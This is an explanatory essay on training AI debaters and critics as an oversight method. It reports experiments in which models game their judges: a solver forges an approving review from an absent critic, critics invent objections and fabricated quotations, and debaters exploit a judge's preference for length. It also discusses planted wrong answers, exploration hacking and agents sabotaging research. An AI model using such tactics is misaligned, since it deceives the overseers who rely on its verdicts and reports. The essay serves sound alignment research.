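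### Debaters who argue against their own beliefs

These experiments classify debaters by whether their assigned answer is right, not by what they believe. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured the beliefs of four models before having them debate. They asked each model the same question five times, then reworded it, and dropped any question on which a model's view changed with the wording. This left 145 of 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas with no agreed answer.

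All four models were more persuasive to an AI judge when they argued for what they apparently believed. The researchers think this supports the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

A simpler explanation is that the judge and the debaters had similar views, perhaps because of similar training, so debaters won more often with positions they believed because the judge already agreed. The judge tended to choose the same position on a question whoever defended it, doing so about 85% of the time in debates where both sides spoke simultaneously. The experiment has no objectively correct answers that could settle which explanation is right.

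A second AI judge, comparing individual arguments without knowing what the models believed, preferred arguments that went against the models' beliefs. It rated those arguments clearer and more relevant. They also contained more evidence and attacked the other side more. A judge who takes detail as a sign of honesty, as some people who are good at spotting lies do, might therefore favour the less sincere debater.

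The models could also choose which side to defend. When the researchers described a judge who probably disagreed with the model, the model often switched to the judge's side, but it rarely switched when they gave no description. The judge's views seem to have influenced these models more than the risk of refutation did, at least on questions where nobody could prove them wrong.

### How often exposure leads to a loss

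None of these experiments reports how often exposing a debater's lie makes that debater lose. In the story experiment, the dishonest debaters generally knew that the answers they defended were wrong, so nearly all of them told at least one lie. They lost 84% of the debates. Some of those losses must have had other causes, such as a stronger case on the honest side, so the chance that a lie went through all four steps of exposure was probably below 84%. In the earlier example, that chance had to reach 83% to deter the debater with the weak case.

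Honest debaters in the same experiment lost 16% of the time for all reasons combined, so false accusations and exposed errors together cannot have led judges to wrongly punish them more often than that. The two losses that followed an exposed falsehood were about 1% of all debates, and Michael and colleagues give no separate count of false accusations that succeeded. If judges did wrongly punish honest debaters 16% of the time, the chance of exposure needed to deter the debater with the good case would rise from 37.5% to 47.5%.

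These judges could forgive an error. Under a strict caught-lie rule, honest debaters who won despite a mistake would have lost, but nobody has counted how many such debaters there were.

AI critics seem to make few false accusations when they have no reason to. Elasky and colleagues found that critics erred mostly by failing to object to wrong solutions rather than by inventing objections to correct ones. But these critics were free to agree with the proposer, whereas a debater who can win by convincing the judge that its opponent lied has a much stronger reason to invent an objection.

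## Experiments on whether training under refutation makes models more accurate or honest

In training, a debater that wins with a false accusation also becomes more likely to make another. Developers run many debates and adjust the model after each batch, making statements more likely if they led to a win and less likely if they led to a loss. This works whether or not the model anticipates a penalty. A given kind of lie becomes rarer when opponents expose it and the debater loses, but more common when it goes unexposed and the debater wins.

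The thresholds for a calculating liar still apply. For the debater with the good case, training gradually makes honesty more common if opponents expose more than 37.5% of its lies, and lying more common if they expose fewer.

But training also favors the lies that work. This debater wins 80% of its rounds when its lie goes unexposed. Suppose it tells two kinds of lie equally often, and opponents expose 70% of one kind and 10% of the other. They expose 40% on average, which is enough to make lying less successful than honesty overall. But the first kind wins 24% of rounds and the second wins 72%, so training removes the first and encourages the second. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that training with a lie detector can make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector, depending partly on how many lies the detector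 catches.

### Opponents that forget how to expose lies

The same process leads to the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared in 2018. A debater stays good at exposing lies only while exposing them wins rounds. If only one debate in 1,000 contains a lie, the opponent gets almost no practice, and later training may overwrite the skill. Once the chance of exposure falls below the threshold, an occasional lie starts to win, and lying spreads until the opponent learns to expose it again. During this cycle the opponent might still check for lies but do it badly, whereas in the inspection game it stopped checking to save effort.

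One remedy is to train each debater against opponents saved from earlier stages, some of which still lie or can expose lies. The first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, trained against such a pool, though later versions did not use one. Irving and colleagues warn that a pool is not guaranteed to prevent the cycle. Honest mistakes may also help, because they keep giving the opponent falsehoods to refute, but spotting arithmetic errors may be poor practice for spotting deliberate deception.

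### The first gains from training debaters

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, were the first to show that training debaters to win could make a judge more accurate. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate questions about short stories that the judge could not read. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, was about four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the versions they were trained from. Training a single consultant to persuade the judge produced no such gain.

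After training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the stories as before, while consultants appeared to quote less and mostly repeated themselves. Competition therefore seems to have encouraged the use of evidence. But refutation added little to judges' accuracy. Judges were right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading arguments from two consultants who had never seen each other's case. They were also as accurate after one-turn debates, which left no chance to reply, as after two-turn debates.

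Arnesen and colleagues also assigned the sides, so their experiment shows that training affected the judge's accuracy but does not show whether refutation makes a model's own answers more accurate.

### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

A Google DeepMind team tested that in August 2026. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* takes its last word from "reinforcement learning from AI feedback", in which one model's verdicts serve as the reward for training another. The experiment used mathematics problems of roughly the difficulty of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. Each round of training had four steps:

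1. A solver reasons in private, then writes a solution and a final answer.
2. A critic reads the solution and writes a short objection, or agrees with it.
3. A weaker model, which never changes during training, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour and the critic's is the rest. Training then adjusts the model.

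The solver and the critic were the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with different instructions. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The solver initially solved slightly fewer than the judge could, but soon solved more.

The solver chose its own answer, so it could avoid refutation by getting the answer right. But no rule specifically penalized a caught lie. The judge had to decide only whether the final answer was correct, so a solver could win despite a false statement in its reasoning, and a critic received no extra penalty for inventing an objection.

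The researchers compared this with training the solver on the judge's verdicts alone and with training it on the true answers. The table gives the highest accuracy on problems kept out of training.

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% | 4 |
| True answers | 77.3% | 1 |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between an unaided judge and an answer key, but that is only two percentage points. The paper's 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak is too high, because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

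The larger difference came after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, which is the usual sign of reward hacking, and the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy held near its peak. This matters most for questions with no answer key, where developers cannot see accuracy fall and so would not know when to stop training.

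Without a critic, the solver learned to add comments that imitated the judge or an approving opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile, and the solver must count the possible orders after lunch. The solver answered 128 instead of the correct 704 because it assumed that the last letter was always still to come and always typed first. It then wrote an imaginary review in which "Bob can't find flaws", although Bob, the critic, had not taken part. The judge accepted the answer.

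With a real critic, the solver did not develop this behaviour, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. In one debate, it used a minimum value that no valid set of numbers could produce. The critic identified the error in fewer than 100 words, and the judge checked this and ruled against the solver.

The researchers also looked for the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared, by testing solvers and critics against opponents from slightly earlier and later stages of training. The critic seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the training and the solver after about 40%, with no clear cycling. But the solver was still wrong on about a quarter of the problems, so the critic still had errors to find, and the test provides little evidence about a system whose falsehoods have become rare.

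### Accusations that pay whether or not they are true

The critic did not become more honest. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. One version of its instructions called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions, while another told it to make the strongest case against the solver. After training, the critic behaved the same way under both. It pointed out steps the solver had skipped, which often convinced the judge, or quibbled about the wording of the problem.

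This is because the critic gets almost no reward for admitting that the solver's answer is right. When the solver is right 75% of the time, the critic has a true objection to the final answer in only one case out of four. In the other three, it is like a debater with a hopeless case, and such cases become more common as the solver improves.

Adding the caught-lie rule would not change this, because a critic who loses for inventing an objection would have lost anyway, but an extra deduction could. If an invented objection wins 30% of the time when nobody exposes it, and exposure brings a deduction equal to one win, inventing objections would stop benefiting the critic on average once the chance of exposure reached 23%. As with other penalties, the deduction would work only if the judge could tell an invented objection from a mistaken one.

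Another idea is to reward both models when both are honest. Irving and colleagues rejected this in 2018 because nobody can define honesty in advance precisely enough to reward it. Models that share a reward could also agree on a consistent set of lies. They conceded that training a powerful system to be convincing sounds dangerous, but thought it was safer to have the models attack each other than cooperate.

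In DeepMind's preliminary runs, critics had no word limit. Their objections grew much longer, and the critics soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. A penalty for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words restored the balance. The researchers believe that without a restriction of this kind, debate training will by default teach models to exploit the judge. However, the limit can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

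When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it voted and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, the critic became bolder. It routinely fabricated quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and raised the solver's accuracy nearly to the level reached with the ordinary judge. Elasky and colleagues had found that rebuttals almost never changed a verdict, but they tested models without training them, and their judges could check the work. A reply seems to help most when the judge is weak and the critic has learned to make false claims.

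Part of the problem is that the critic found it harder to convince the judge that an answer was false than to notice this itself. In a separate test, the researchers used the answer key to reward the critic when the judge reached the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model readily learned to tell right answers from wrong ones when rewarded for its own judgement. If convincing the judge with true objections stays this difficult, training will favour other ways of influencing the verdict.

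*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* contrasts its results with a concurrent experiment on easier competition problems, in which critics exploited the judge more as training went on. The critics learned to condemn both correct and incorrect solutions in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a version where the critic spoke twice, it learned to agree at first and then denounce the solution in its final speech, when the solver could no longer reply. Critics took longer to mislead a stronger judge.

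The solver in that experiment still became more accurate. Training responds to differences in reward, so if a judge accepted 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, correct solutions would still be rewarded five times as often. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that bad reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. A critic that objects to every solution may therefore do limited harm to the solver's accuracy, though users could not trust its objections.

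DeepMind used harder problems, more capable models and a strict word limit on critics. Any of these could explain why its judge performed better, and no experiment has varied them one at a time.

### Whether the critic has to learn

Training both the solver and the critic is expensive, so it would help to know whether a critic that stays fixed while the solver trains would do as well. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this using a cheaper substitute for training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and up to 20 replies to every critique. A weaker model scored the results. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the solver submitted the highest-scoring of, for example, ten solutions and the critic chose its critiques in the same way.

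On programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge liked best made the answers less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this, though choosing the critic's most damaging objections brought no measurable gain over using its ordinary ones. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy further on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs, where extra thinking time helped the solver more than debate did.

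This would suggest that a competent critic can deter dishonesty even if it does not adapt. DeepMind's preliminary runs suggest otherwise, since a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic. The most likely explanation is that picking the best of ten or twenty solutions gives few chances to exploit a fixed critic's weaknesses, while a solver in training has thousands of chances to learn what that critic misses. Arcadia Alignment's method also treats each question separately, so it cannot detect a trick that would work on all of them.

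Such tricks are a particular danger in training, because a model that learns to fool the judge on a few problems may then fool it on many others. DeepMind found that gains in the judge's approval carried over to new problems more fully than gains from training on true answers. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific.

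Arcadia Alignment's main experiment covered only 28 questions, and its estimates of the critic's effect were too noisy to rule out a small benefit from optimising the critic. Its critics also could not reason in private. They sometimes announced several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, and by then the judge no longer trusted them.

### Models told to give wrong answers

These experiments measure whether refutation makes answers more accurate, but none of them shows that a wrong answer was a lie. A solver that writes 128 may have made an error. Its imaginary review looks more like deceit, but it could equally be a habit that training rewarded and that reflects no belief.

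DeepMind came closest to testing lying when it instructed the solver to solve the problem correctly in private, plan a subtle mistake and present a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. At first the solver often obeyed, though not always skilfully. One visible solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training went on, the solver ignored the instruction and solved the problems, and its accuracy recovered to about the same peak as under normal instructions.

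This is good evidence that rewards can override an instruction to deceive, but weaker evidence that exposure by an opponent does so, because the solver also stopped following the instruction when there was no critic. A judge who can solve two thirds of the problems alone will reject many wrong answers without a critic. The critic's contribution was again to keep the judge reliable afterwards.

In another version, the researchers told the critic to mislead the judge too, and they weakened the judge. Throughout training, this critic kept inventing arithmetic errors and the judge kept believing them. The solver's accuracy still improved, to about the same peak as with an ordinary critic. Training therefore removed deception only where it lost rounds, even though the solver and critic shared the same weights.

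The researchers call this a fairly mild test. An instruction is easy to abandon when following it leads to losses. A model that had acquired a deceptive aim in earlier training might behave differently, for instance by answering correctly during training to keep that aim.

### When winning would be evidence of honesty

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what developers would have to establish before they could rely on debate training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The argument needs four claims:

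1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the whole game, where neither could do much better by arguing differently.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system's answers are wrong in no more than a small share of cases.
3. The share stays small while the system is in use, because training continues.
4. The company can tolerate that many wrong answers.

The first claim could fail if a model deliberately avoids trying certain arguments, a behaviour called exploration hacking. Training can reinforce only what a model does, so a debater that never tried a particular good refutation would never learn to use it, and lies that only this refutation could expose would keep winning. The results would look stable, as they did in DeepMind's later checkpoints, even though better strategies existed. One possible test is to keep training one debater while holding the other fixed and see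 whether the fixed one starts to lose. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably, and they expect this to require methods that examine the model's internals.

The second claim requires a form of debate in which obfuscated arguments lose. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate for this, which works only for stable arguments. The claim also requires good judges. Random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but models can learn to exploit a consistent bias, as they did with the preference for long objections in DeepMind's experiment. Human judges have consistent biases too, and Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the argument to support.

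For the fourth claim, they assume that the system chose its remaining errors to do as much damage together as possible. Suppose serious harm would take 200 bad actions, and the agent takes 10,000 actions before the company wipes its computers and starts again. The error rate would then have to stay below 2%. In their example, the agent works for about 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection. The company uses the agent's report only if it passes several separate debates about whether it is true.

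Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind. Their sketch also departs from the ordinary meaning of honesty by defining it as giving correct answers, so a sincerely mistaken system counts as dishonest and one that misleads people with a true report counts as honest. They acknowledge that a debate about whether a report contains untrue claims might miss a report that is true but misleading, and suggest also holding debates about the agent's individual actions.
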